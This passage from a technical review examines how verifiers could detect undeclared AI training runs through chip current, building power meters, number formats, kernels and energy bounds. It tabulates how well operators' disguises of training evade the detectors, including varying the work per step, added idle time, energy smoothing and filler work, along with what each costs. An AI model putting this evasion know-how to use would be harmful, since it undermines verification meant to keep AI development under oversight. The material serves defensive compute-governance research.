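Both studies used an H200 hosted by the same company, possibly the same card. They therefore provide almost no evidence about how much the signal varies between cards, let alone between chip models or manufacturers. The counter-based classifier transferred well to new NVIDIA chips, which Gargiulo and Kulp find encouraging, but the same has not yet been shown for classification based on current.

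The model in the second study was also extremely small. Its 168 million weights take up 0.34 GB at 16 bits, which an H200 can read in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Software delays between steps probably affected its decode much more than they would with a model hundreds of times larger. An operator serving many models under changing load would also have much more to declare. Kimpson didn't test how the effort of recording references grows with the number of workloads.

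Large training runs would produce a different trace. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. In NVIDIA's benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B, a step took 12.8 seconds, so most five-second recordings would contain no complete update. Longer recordings would capture one, but when many chips share the optimizer state, each chip's part of the update may last less than a millisecond, as calculated earlier. The pause while chips exchange gradients might provide another lull to look for, but neither study involved more than one chip.

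Neither study included an operator who adjusted the disguise after seeing how the detector responded. The second also left out diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect in both earlier experiments. Its result of at least 99.9 percent therefore applies to five fixed disguises and can't be compared directly with the lower figures for diluted LoRA.

Installing the sensors may be harder in a large data center. The H200 in these tests is a plug-in card with its own power cable, which a coil can go around, though Kimpson notes that the coil missed the current the card draws through its slot. The chips in large training clusters usually sit on a shared board and have no separate cable, so a verifier would need to build a sensor into the board or measure the whole server. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access, protection against tampering with the probe, and probably continuous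 on-site monitoring.

Combining several sensors could make a workload harder to disguise, since the operator would have to fool all of them at once. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the research-funding site Manifund, describes a follow-up to the counter study that will try this. The budget covers six consumer graphics cards, a thermal camera, microphones, temperature and magnetic sensors, and a $150 Rogowski coil.

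## What a simulation shows at a building's power meter

Clipping a current sensor to every chip in a large data center would be slow and expensive. A few power meters where electricity enters the building, or a row of racks, would be much easier to install and guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, an October 2026 paper by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, uses a simulation to test whether such a meter could reveal training. In the simulation, the verifier owns the meter and the operator can't tamper with it, but the operator knows how the detector works, including its alarm threshold.

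### Why training has a rhythm

The indicator of training is a rise and fall in the whole building's power with each training step, about once a second in the simulation. It occurs because the chips in synchronized training compute together and then pause together to exchange gradients.

The model of training power comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of whether AI data centers could set off oscillations in the grid. In the model, a training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each step, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. Step length varies randomly by about 10 percent.

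Random variation averages out over many steps, but real runs also slow down for longer periods. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link delays the whole run. According to research on production clusters that the paper cites, such faults can cut speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Daily temperature changes also shifted the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training by 1 to 2 percent. The simulated rhythm therefore drifts from its starting value and gradually returns.

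Ko and Zhu left serving out because they regarded it as intermittent and expected it to run on separate, lower-power equipment. The researchers therefore built their own model of serving, which adds three kinds of variation to a constant load:

- **Decode** adds noise with no fixed rhythm, because requests join and leave a server's batch at every step and the amount of work keeps changing.
- **Uneven use of experts** in mixture-of-experts models makes this noise stronger or weaker over several seconds.
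- **Prefill** adds a short pulse for each prompt, and prompts arrive at random.

In the simulated building, the main workload uses 90 percent of the power that goes to AI. Four small training runs share 5 percent, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5 percent. The main workload is training in the forbidden case and serving in the permitted one. The small jobs run in both cases, so the detector has to find one strong rhythm in the power draw among several weak ones.

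### How the tracker follows the rhythm

The usual way to find a rhythm is to compute a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. A steady rhythm produces a sharp peak, but if the rhythm drifts during the recording, the peak spreads out and may disappear into the noise. The researchers instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a peak as it moves. It works in five steps:

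1. **Cut the trace into frames.** Five minutes of readings give 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. **Compute a spectrum for each frame.** The tracker searches between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second and divides this range into 23 narrow bands.
3. **Measure the contrast.** The tracker compares the strength of each band with the median for that frame. This prevents a slow change in the building's total power from looking like a rhythm.
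4. **Find the best path.** A path visits one band in each frame. It gains the contrast of every band it visits and pays a penalty whenever it moves to a different band.
5. **Compare the path's score with a threshold.** A score above the threshold raises an alarm.

The contrast of band k in frame j is:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

Here S is the strength of the band and M is the median strength across the 23 bands in that frame. A band of typical strength has a contrast of 0, and a band ten times as strong has a contrast of 2.3. The score of the best path is then:

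V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here n is the number of frames, kⱼ is the band the path visits in frame j, and λ is the penalty for moving by one band, which the researchers set to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths, of which there are about 10^49. The tracker avoids trying each one by keeping only the best path that ends at each band in a frame, then extending those 23 paths to the next frame. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons for a five-minute trace.

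Without the penalty, a path could jump to the strongest band in every frame, and pure noise would get a high score. A training rhythm usually changes frequency slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. In simulated serving, the strong bands are scattered, and the penalty for jumping between them is larger than what they add to the score.

The researchers set the threshold at the score that 1 percent of permitted traces exceed, which was about 0.91. At that score, after penalties, the bands along the path average about 2.5 times the median strength. An example serving trace in the paper scored 0.73.

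### Results for undisguised training

The researchers simulated 200 traces with a large training run and 200 without, and repeated this for several amounts of drift. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the tracker detected every training run when drift was small or moderate, and 96 percent of them when drift was largest. An approximately optimal test, which was given the average spectrum of both kinds of building in advance, detected all of them.

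The two fixed-frequency tests did much worse. One looks for the highest peak in the spectrum of the whole trace. It detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 percent with slight drift and 23 percent with moderate drift. The other works only if the rhythm stays in phase for the full five minutes. It never detected more than 3 percent of runs, because random variation in step length alone puts the rhythm out of phase.

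A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window would still produce about three false alarms a day in each building. The rate is also uncertain because it depends on the two highest-scoring traces out of 200.

### What the meter has to do

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection to 32 percent, because the high and low phases of a one-second rhythm cancel out.

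Two readings per second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out faster changes. At that rate, a rhythm of 1.3 cycles per second appears as a false one at 0.7, which the tracker can still follow. Many real meters filter out the changes that cause false rhythms, and would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search range.

Detection also depends on how much of the rhythmic swing in power reaches the meter through the wiring from the chips. In the simulation, detection barely changed when the wiring removed half the swing, but it fell to between 45 and 63 percent when the wiring removed nearly all of the swing near the middle of the search range.

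Operators' existing meters may not meet even these modest requirements. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, where the power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second and the operator logs a value only every few seconds. Microsoft's row-level readings, taken every two seconds, would also be too slow. A verifier would need to install its own meters, and would want to anyway to avoid relying on the operator.

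### What disguises achieved and what they cost

The researchers tested eight types of disguise at 46 settings in total. The tracker detected at least 95 percent of the training at 43 of those settings. The table shows the tracker's worst result for each type, including a second version of work variation that the researchers tested separately.

| Type of disguise | Lowest detection rate in five-minute windows | Measured cost |
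|---|---|---|
| Varying the work in each step | 27% | No loss of speed, but 93–267% more compute to learn as much |
| Adding irregular idle time | 76% | 159% more time |
| Making the rhythm drift | 97% | Up to several times as long |
| Shifting the start of steps | 100% | Not measured |
| Moving the rhythm within the search range | 100% | Not measured |
| Softening the changes in power | 100% | Not measured |
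| Filling the pauses with other work | 100% | Only an upper limit |
| Mixing training with other workloads | 100% | Not measured |

Most of these disguises worked well against the fixed-frequency tests. Varying the work hid 88 percent of windows from these tests without slowing training, so a verifier that used a simple spectrum test could miss most of a disguised run.

The mixing result is less reassuring than it looks, because the tracker may have detected jobs other than the main run. When the simulation reduced the main run's share of the power, it gave the rest to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. In a separate test, three other classifiers still detected all of the training when unrelated work took up half the load.

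Varying the work is expensive because of how models learn. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but with diminishing returns. A standard formula gives the progress from one step, as a share of the most it could achieve:

progress = B / (B + B₀)

Here B is the batch size and B₀ is the noise scale, a property of the model and its data. A batch equal to the noise scale makes 50 percent of the possible progress. A batch ten times larger makes 91 percent, so it uses ten times as much text for 1.8 times the progress. When batch sizes vary widely between steps, the largest batches waste much of their data.

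The researchers measured the extra compute this disguise requires by training a small language model on one A100. The first version of the disguise hid 55 percent of windows and needed 267 percent more compute to reach the same loss. The second hid 73 percent and needed 93 percent more compute, or 81 percent more after the researchers retuned the training settings. The second version would nearly double the cost of a run, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that even doubling it would deter some governments.

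It isn't clear whether large models would face the same penalty. The test model had 30 million weights and trained on 400 million tokens, which takes about 500 million times fewer operations than training Llama 3.1 405B took. The formula had also predicted 163 percent for the first version, compared with the 267 percent measured.

### Watching for a whole day

A large training run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can combine evidence from many windows. For each five-minute window, the researchers calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated permitted windows that scored at least as high. They converted p into a measure of evidence, e = 1/(2√p), and multiplied these values together over the day. A typical permitted window has a p of about 0.5 and multiplies the total by about 0.7, while a window with a p of 0.0025 multiplies it by 10. An alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000.

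If the windows are independent, this rule keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 1,000 however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, it raised three false alarms.

| Time watched | First version detected | Second version detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | not reported |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would add little. In 25 of 200 simulated runs with the second version, the evidence didn't grow on average, so the rule would probably never flag those runs. A more sensitive tracker might catch some of them. A tracker that adds up the evidence from all paths, instead of using only the best path, raised detection of the second version from 28 to 36 percent of windows.

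### Simulated and real training

All of these detection rates come from artificial traces. Ko and Zhu said their model resembled public power traces and matched the experience of data center engineers, but they had no whole-facility measurements to test it against. The researchers reply that the main settings for training come from published measurements. They didn't have the equipment to repeat the test with a real cluster and an external meter, but they plan to. A single chip would be a poor substitute because it never waits for other chips. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts.

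Vercellino and colleagues released readings from up to 64 H100s that could provide a partial check in the meantime. The readings were taken often enough for the tracker, but they come from the processors' own sensors, so they wouldn't show how the signal changes on its way to a building's meter.

The assumed speed of the rhythm may be a bigger problem. Choukse and colleagues report that power dips can be less than a second to tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. A step took about 6.2 seconds in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B and 12.8 seconds in NVIDIA's benchmark of the same model. Both are longer than the longest period in the search range, about 3.3 seconds. Shorter cycles within each step might still be visible, but the simulation doesn't include them.

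The researchers say a verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. A 16-second frame holds about five cycles of the slowest rhythm in the current range. To hold as many 12.8-second steps, a frame would have to last about a minute. That seems practical for a run that lasts weeks, but no one has measured detection or false-alarm rates for rhythms that slow. The researchers also say an operator who slowed the rhythm on purpose would need larger batches, which eventually make learning less efficient. That loss of efficiency wouldn't apply to a run whose steps were already slow for ordinary reasons.

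### The serving model

Measurements partly support the idea that serving has no shared rhythm. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) found that a serving chip's power closely follows the number of active requests, which changes as users come and go. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes swings in serving power to the mix of short and long prompts. It also found that splitting long prompts into smaller pieces, a common practice, made power change 35 percent more slowly on average under heavy load. But its main measurements come from one consumer graphics card, and its main estimate for a large site assumes that the site's servers are independent.

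Wang and colleagues found that serving can also be periodic when a fixed number of requests is kept running, with a period close to the average time needed to answer a request. At 40 tokens per second, only answers of roughly 24 to 130 tokens would produce a period within the tracker's search range. The cycles would also have to line up across many servers to be visible at the building's meter.

The researchers say they deliberately made simulated serving noisy, so that it fluctuates more within the search range than training does. They also modeled it as one huge server, whereas the combined fluctuations of 100 independent servers would be only about 10 times those of one of them. Both choices should make training harder to detect, but neither accounts for the possibility that real serving has a rhythm.

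The researchers recommend that a verifier set the threshold using recordings from the building itself. The operator would then have to prove that no training took place during those recordings. Kimpson found the same difficulty with reference recordings of a single chip.

### Other periodic loads

An alarm means that something in the building has a rhythm like that of training. To see how often other work would cause one, the researchers tested five loads that don't train a model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, serving with requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a chip's power controller switching back and forth. Three classifiers that had perfectly separated ordinary training from serving each labeled at least 97 percent of the traces from every load as training.

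The researchers argue that no detector can separate two workloads that produce the same power trace, so more features or faster readings wouldn't solve this. They suggest listing the known rhythms in each building, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. The verifier would need access to the building's equipment to make the list, and training whose rhythm matches one on the list would be harder to detect.

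Some of these rhythms may weaken relative to synchronized training in a large cluster. The controller rhythm appeared on a single A100, but controllers on separate chips should not be in step. Across 10,000 chips, that rhythm should grow only about 100-fold, while the rhythm of synchronized training grows 10,000-fold. Prefill-only chips and large batches of stored prompts are a more serious concern, because both can repeat the same work at regular intervals.

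The tracker also can't distinguish a large forbidden run from a smaller permitted one. Doing so would require estimating total computation, and Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings constrain that estimate only weakly.

### Energy storage and smoothing

Enough of the energy storage described earlier would make the building's power look flat without slowing training. The researchers acknowledge that this would remove the signal from their meter, but they didn't simulate it. The operator would have to pay for the equipment, the wear from charging and discharging at every step, and the energy lost each time.

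Equipment that smooths a site's power draw may not cost much. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that handles up to 10 kilowatts, needs no software changes and uses $3,500 worth of parts. At that price, parts for a 100-megawatt site would cost about $35 million, which is small compared with the price of the chips. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes in power over thirty seconds or more, which would leave very little of a one-second rhythm. Operators may install such equipment just to protect the grid.

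The researchers propose putting a second meter between the store and the chips, where the power still fluctuates. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with training. Both options are simple if the store serves a whole building or row. If it is inside the racks, which Choukse and colleagues consider the best place, the meters have to go there too. The 83,000-chip site has about 2,300 racks of 36 chips each. Every rack in a synchronized run has the same rhythm, so a verifier might need to check only some of them, but the operator must not be able to predict which.

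Smoothing power with software involves no energy store that could be monitored. The operator of that site ran filler work during pauses and reports that this "completely mitigated" the power pulses from training while reducing performance by less than 3 percent. In the simulation, however, the tracker detected every run that used filler work. Both results could be right, because the tracker can find a small regular fluctuation that is hard to see on a chart. No one has published a test of the tracker on power data from a cluster that uses such software.

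### Training without a shared rhythm

The study covers only training in which all the chips step together, and leaves asynchronous training out of scope. The researchers did test one run they call asynchronous, in which the rhythm drifted and slipped heavily. Their three classifiers detected it in 47, 59 and 100 percent of traces. But that run still had a single rhythm, whereas methods such as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo let each group of chips work at its own pace.

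Chips within each group still compute and wait together, so the building's power should contain many weaker rhythms instead of one strong one. A meter on a single group might detect its rhythm more easily than a building-wide meter could. Choukse and colleagues warned in 2025 that asynchronous methods could make models less accurate, but Google's later results suggest this may not keep developers from using them.

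## Quantized arithmetic and custom kernels

The methods so far infer training from side effects such as power, memory use and traffic. A verifier with deeper access could inspect the number format a chip calculates in and the programs, called kernels, that it runs. Both are weak evidence of training, because developers now train large models in the low-precision formats once associated with inference, and a backward pass can use the same kernels as a forward pass. The number format still matters because it affects how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter.

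### Number formats

Quantization means rounding numbers so that they fit in fewer bits, which saves memory and lets a chip multiply more of them per second. According to NVIDIA's technical report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's GB200 chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and four times as fast in 4-bit. On the GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit.

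Short formats are much less exact. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. To make the format usable, the software divides numbers into small blocks and gives each block a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, dividing it by a scale factor of 0.02 gives 6, the top of the range. A weight of 0.045 in the same block becomes 2.25, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.04.

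NVIDIA's own format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers with an 8-bit scale factor for each block, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and averages 4.25 bits per number.

### Whether low precision means serving

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that precision was unlikely to separate training from serving reliably, and pointed to a company that had already trained a large model in 8 bits. They thought precision might be more useful for telling AI from non-AI work. Short formats are still riskier in training, which adds up a huge number of tiny changes that rounding could wipe out, than in serving, where the model only has to give nearly the same answers after rounding.

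The evidence for their view is now much stronger. According to *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek was the first to train a model with 671 billion weights using 8-bit numbers scaled in blocks. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) calls 8-bit training essential for training large mixture-of-experts models efficiently, and estimates that it saves about 16 GB of activation memory per chip on DeepSeek's model.

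Training in 4 bits has followed quickly. NVIDIA's 2025 report describes a 12-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several 4-bit methods on two models. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker AMD, describes training in the industry-standard format. The largest published example is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an NVIDIA model with 550 billion weights.

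| Source | Weights | Training tokens | Result in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 62.58% on a knowledge test, against 62.62% when trained in 8 bits |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Loss less than 1.2% above 16-bit training |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | Loss less than 0.81% above 16-bit training |
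| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | About 2 billion | Loss 0.2% above 16-bit training |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | Loss less than 0.4% above 16-bit training on average |

NVIDIA got the 0.4 percent figure by switching to 16-bit arithmetic at three points in the training run of its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and measuring how much the loss improved, without training a second copy in 16 bits. The model uses 55 billion of its weights for each token, so by the 6N rule its initial training took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two thirds of the European threshold. NVIDIA had already used the same training method for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with 120 billion weights and a training set of 25 trillion tokens.

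A rule that treated 4-bit work as serving would therefore have missed some of NVIDIA's largest training runs. A rule that treated 16-bit work as training would also fail, because NVIDIA publishes Nemotron 3 Ultra in both 16-bit and 4-bit versions, and anyone can serve the 16-bit version.

The format software rounds numbers to can differ from the format the chip multiplies them in. Wang and colleagues used AMD chips without 4-bit circuits, so their software rounded each number to 4 bits, then converted it back to a higher-precision format for multiplication. A counter on the multiplication circuits would have recorded the higher-precision format.

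### Mixed formats

A 4-bit training run still uses longer formats for some work, and a monitor might look for that mixture. NVIDIA's method keeps the final 15 percent of the network in 16 bits, and stores the gradients, the optimizer state and a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. These exceptions seem necessary for now, since training broke down after about 300 billion tokens when Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in 4 bits.

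Serving also mixes number formats. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes a KV cache that stores some numbers in 16 bits and the rest in 8, with part of the attention calculation running in 4 bits. A mixture of formats alone is therefore no better than a single format for distinguishing training from inference.

The way a chip rounds numbers could be a more specific sign of training. Ordinary rounding turns many small gradients into zero, which biases training. NVIDIA's 2025 method instead rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result equals the original number. The method uses this stochastic rounding only for gradients, and NVIDIA's recent chips have built-in support for it. Counting stochastic rounding operations might help identify training, but no one appears to have tested this. The approach would also need regular updating,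 because the best method in Agrusa and colleagues' comparison had already replaced stochastic rounding of gradients with a different technique.

### Effects on the other indicators

Quantization changes several of the earlier calculations, and some of the changes help the verifier.

**Memory.** NVIDIA's 4-bit training method needs about 16.6 bytes per weight, including the 4-bit copy, while serving the same model in 4 bits needs about 0.56. Training state is therefore about 29 times the size of the served weights, compared with 8 times in the 16-bit example. A large KV cache or sharding can still hide this difference.

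Faster arithmetic doesn't shrink the gradients that accelerators exchange during training. NVIDIA combines them in 32 bits, while DeepSeek-V4 uses 16 bits for its experts' gradients, which halves that traffic. In the earlier Llama example, sending the gradients took about 2 percent of each step. If 4-bit arithmetic made everything else four times faster and the network stayed the same, that share would rise to about 8 percent, which should make the exchange easier to spot.

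**Arithmetic intensity.** Some operators store weights in 4 bits but calculate in 16, so each byte of weights read from memory supports four times as many operations as with 16-bit weights. Ignoring the KV cache, a B200 would reach the point where compute and memory bandwidth limit it equally with about 70 users in a batch instead of 281, so ordinary decode would look more like training.

Many training updates are too small to move a weight from one 4-bit value to the next. Wang and colleagues also describe 4-bit weights that flip back and forth while their higher-precision master copies barely change. A monitor that samples the 4-bit weights may therefore need a larger sample than one that can read the master copy.

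### Why a kernel is weak evidence

A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator and usually carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The host computer starts a long series of them for each training step or batch of requests. Many come from standard libraries and have descriptive names, which suggest what the chip is doing but don't prove it, because programmers choose the names.

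The calculation inside the kernel isn't much more revealing. Consider a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers per token and produces 16,384, and suppose it processes 8,192 tokens. With X for the inputs, W for the weights and G for the gradients of the outputs, the three matrix products of a training step are:

| Product | Purpose | Sizes of the two matrices | A forward pass with the same sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
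| W X | Layer's output | 16,384 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 8,192 | This layer |
| Wᵀ G | Gradient for the layer before | 4,096 × 16,384 and 16,384 × 8,192 | A layer that narrows 16,384 numbers to 4,096 |
| G Xᵀ | Gradient for the weights | 16,384 × 8,192 and 8,192 × 4,096 | A layer with 8,192 inputs and 16,384 outputs, processing 4,096 tokens |

Each product takes about 1.1 trillion operations. The match in the middle row is common because language models often follow a layer that widens the data with one that narrows it again. The same library can handle all three products, and NVIDIA used one set of 4-bit kernels for them when it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra.

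The sizes are more useful to a verifier that knows the declared model. If no layer of that model has 8,192 inputs, the product in the last row needs an explanation. The order of the products would also help, since the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. Both checks need the profiler readings that Rahman and Tajdari considered too slow to collect continuously.

An unfamiliar kernel isn't suspicious in itself. DeepSeek-V4's design would have needed hundreds of small standard operations, and DeepSeek replaced most of them with fused kernels, which combine several operations in one program. The company uses its custom kernels for both training and serving, and designed its libraries to give bit-for-bit identical results in each. One of these kernels, MegaMoE, combines the calculations in a mixture-of-experts layer with the communication between chips. In serving, it was 1.5 to 1.73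 times as fast as strong alternatives that ran the two separately.

### What a rewritten kernel can and can't change

Custom kernels change some of the traces that a training run leaves but not others:

| Trace | Effect of rewriting the kernels |
|---|---|
| Names and number of kernels | Can change completely |
| Number format | Can change, as far as the model's accuracy allows |
| Timing and depth of pauses | Can change to some extent |
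| Number of operations | About 6N per token remain for ordinary full training |
| Weight updates | Remain, since a run that doesn't change the weights isn't training |
| Gradient exchange | Remains when groups of chips train one model together, though its size and timing can vary |

The remaining traces are either hard for a verifier to observe, like weight updates, or easy to confuse with permitted work, like the number of operations. Gradient exchange is the easiest to observe because it passes through the network.

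Timing falls in between. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a single optimizer update could be visible in a chip's current even when inference ran before and after it, but they limit this finding to the configurations they tested. Ordinary engineering could weaken the signal. The DeepSeek-V4 report notes that heavily fused kernels keep the processors, memory and network busy at the same time, which leaves fewer lulls in activity.

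DeepSeek also trains most of the model with an optimizer called Muon. Adam's update mostly moves data, but Muon's includes ten rounds of matrix multiplication for each weight matrix, so activity may drop less during the update. No one appears to have published a recording of current draw during a Muon update.

No detection rate has been published for training that uses custom kernels, whether as a disguise or for speed. The burden on the developer is also unknown. Writing fast kernels takes scarce expertise, but a leading developer already employs people who do it, and their kernels may run faster than the standard ones.

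### Making chips refuse to train

If a verifier can't recognize a backward pass reliably, it might try to prevent one. Scher and Thiergart consider several versions of this idea:

| Restriction | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Block training operations such as the backward pass | Low | 2–15 years |
| Run only code certified for a particular model and server | Medium | 2–5 years |
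| Require a verifier's signature for each workload | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Use firmware to limit chips to approved functions | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Make chips that are efficient only at serving | Medium | 1–4 years |

Scher and Thiergart grade blocking the backward pass lowest and warn that it may be impossible. The matrix products above show why. A circuit multiplies whatever matrices it receives, and nothing in the numbers identifies a matrix as a gradient. Scher and Thiergart expect that a successful version would have to replace the usual AI software with approved libraries and prevent developers from writing code outside them.

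Restricting chips to an approved list of programs avoids the need to recognize training. In one example, an international authority would certify the code for running a specific Llama model on a specific type of server, and the chips would run nothing else. The authority would have to certify the whole program, including the order of its kernels and the data they may change. Approving each kernel separately wouldn't be enough, because a matrix multiplication kernel approved for serving can also compute a gradient.

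Honest operators would make changes more slowly, because they would need a new certificate whenever they changed a model or improved a kernel. Kernel improvements can be large. By DeepSeek's figures, an operator without a kernel like MegaMoE would serve 33 to 42 percent more slowly. The restriction also has to withstand an owner who tries to remove it, which Scher and Thiergart think could be very difficult to ensure on existing hardware.

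### Chips built only for serving

Several companies already sell chips designed for serving, including Groq and Amazon, which makes Inferentia. Finding only such chips in a data center doesn't rule out a large training run there, because a chip that is good at serving isn't necessarily bad at training. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post about repurposing Inferentia for training, and conclude that future chips would have to be inefficient at training by design to provide good evidence against it. Some current chips may already be inefficient enough because they can perform operations only in an inflexible order.

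Omitting longer number formats now looks like a less convincing way to limit a chip to inference, because recent results show that most of the arithmetic in training can work in 4 bits. Known methods still need longer formats for some layers and for the weight updates, though researchers are working to remove these exceptions. For now, a chip without those formats would be a poor choice for a long training run, but it might also be a poor choice for serving, given the formats that DeepSeek-V4 uses.

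A serving-only chip has a practical advantage over a software restriction, because inspectors could examine the design once and then check that the installed chips match it. But replacing the chips now in use would take years, and a design based on today's language models might not suit later ones. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a determined operator would work hard to overcome the chip's limits.

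### How much computation a power meter can miss

Since neither the format nor the kernels identify training, a verifier might instead estimate an upper limit on how much undeclared work of any kind could have taken place. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues used power metering to calculate how many extra operations an operator could perform without making the energy total look too high. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the operator really performed the work it declared.

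The total has three parts:

E = r₁D + r₂H + E₀

D is the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones. Each declared operation takes energy r₁ and each hidden one takes r₂. E₀ is overhead, the energy the chip would use without doing any arithmetic.

The verifier doesn't know r₁ exactly, because it depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. In tests on an A100, the format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5 and the values by 1.9. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any total that honest work could produce:

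E ≤ r_max D + E₀,max

The most hidden work fits under this limit when the declared work and the overhead use as little energy as possible. Writing r_min for the lowest energy per declared operation and ΔE₀ for the range of the overhead, the limit becomes:

H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) D + ΔE₀] / r₂

Now divide by C, the most operations the chip could perform in the same period in the declared format, and write u for D/C, the share of the chip that the declared work uses. This gives the **energy cap**:

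H/C ≤ u (r_max − r_min) / r₂ + ΔE₀ / (r₂C)

The hidden work also needs time on the chip, which gives the **capacity cap**:

H/C ≤ (1 − u) γ

γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. If the declared work uses half the chip in 16 bits and the hidden work runs in 8 bits, which is twice as fast, then γ = 2. The capacity cap is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1, so the idle half of the chip could perform as many operations as the whole chip could in 16 bits.

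The bound is the smaller of the two caps. For 16-bit declared work on the A100, r₁ ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The cheapest hidden 8-bit operation took 0.51, and overhead varied by 41.2 watts. With these values the energy cap is about 2.14u + 0.26:

| Share of the chip used by declared work | Energy cap | Capacity cap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
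| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work makes the expected energy less certain but leaves less time for hidden work. The bound on hidden work is highest where the energy and time limits are equal. In that worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

### What the bound means in practice

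The 1.16 figure may overstate what an operator could achieve, because it assumes that every quantity takes its most favorable value at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested real schedules on an A100, comparing honest runs with runs that contained hidden work but used about the same total energy. The largest amount of hidden work that passed the verifier's test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

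Neither number measures hidden training. The operations that used the least energy in the study multiplied zeros, which does no useful work. Calculations from a real language model, run mostly in 8 bits, took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. The hidden operations in the 0.41 test took 0.54 picojoules each, so the same energy would have powered realistic work on only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity. Using 2.53 in the formula for the bound lowers the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.40.

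The researchers then added checks and assumptions one at a time. The last column applies each bound to 10,000 A100s running for 90 days, which could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^25 16-bit operations:

| What the verifier knows, added in order | Bound | Operations the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Energy total and declared number format | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Energy the declared work should take, from running it again on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
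| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The meter couldn't rule out a run almost three times the size of the European threshold when it had only the energy total and the format, but with everything in the table it could rule out any run larger than about a seventh of the threshold. This scaling is rough because the study covers a single chip and doesn't address how the bound works when an operator can divide its work among thousands of chips.

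The stronger bounds aren't available today. Running the declared work again helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the operator used, since clock speed and voltage affect the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the bound stays close to 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the chip could certify its own clock, the site could fix it, or an antenna could detect it from outside, but none of these methods is ready for use. The last two rows also depend partly on assumptions about the hidden work that the verifier can't check with a power meter.

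The worst case also depends on the number format of the hidden work, and would fall from 1.16 to 0.66 if the verifier could assume 16 bits. The paper calls that assumption reasonable when the hidden work is training a leading model, on the grounds that 8-bit integer training isn't a viable way to produce one.

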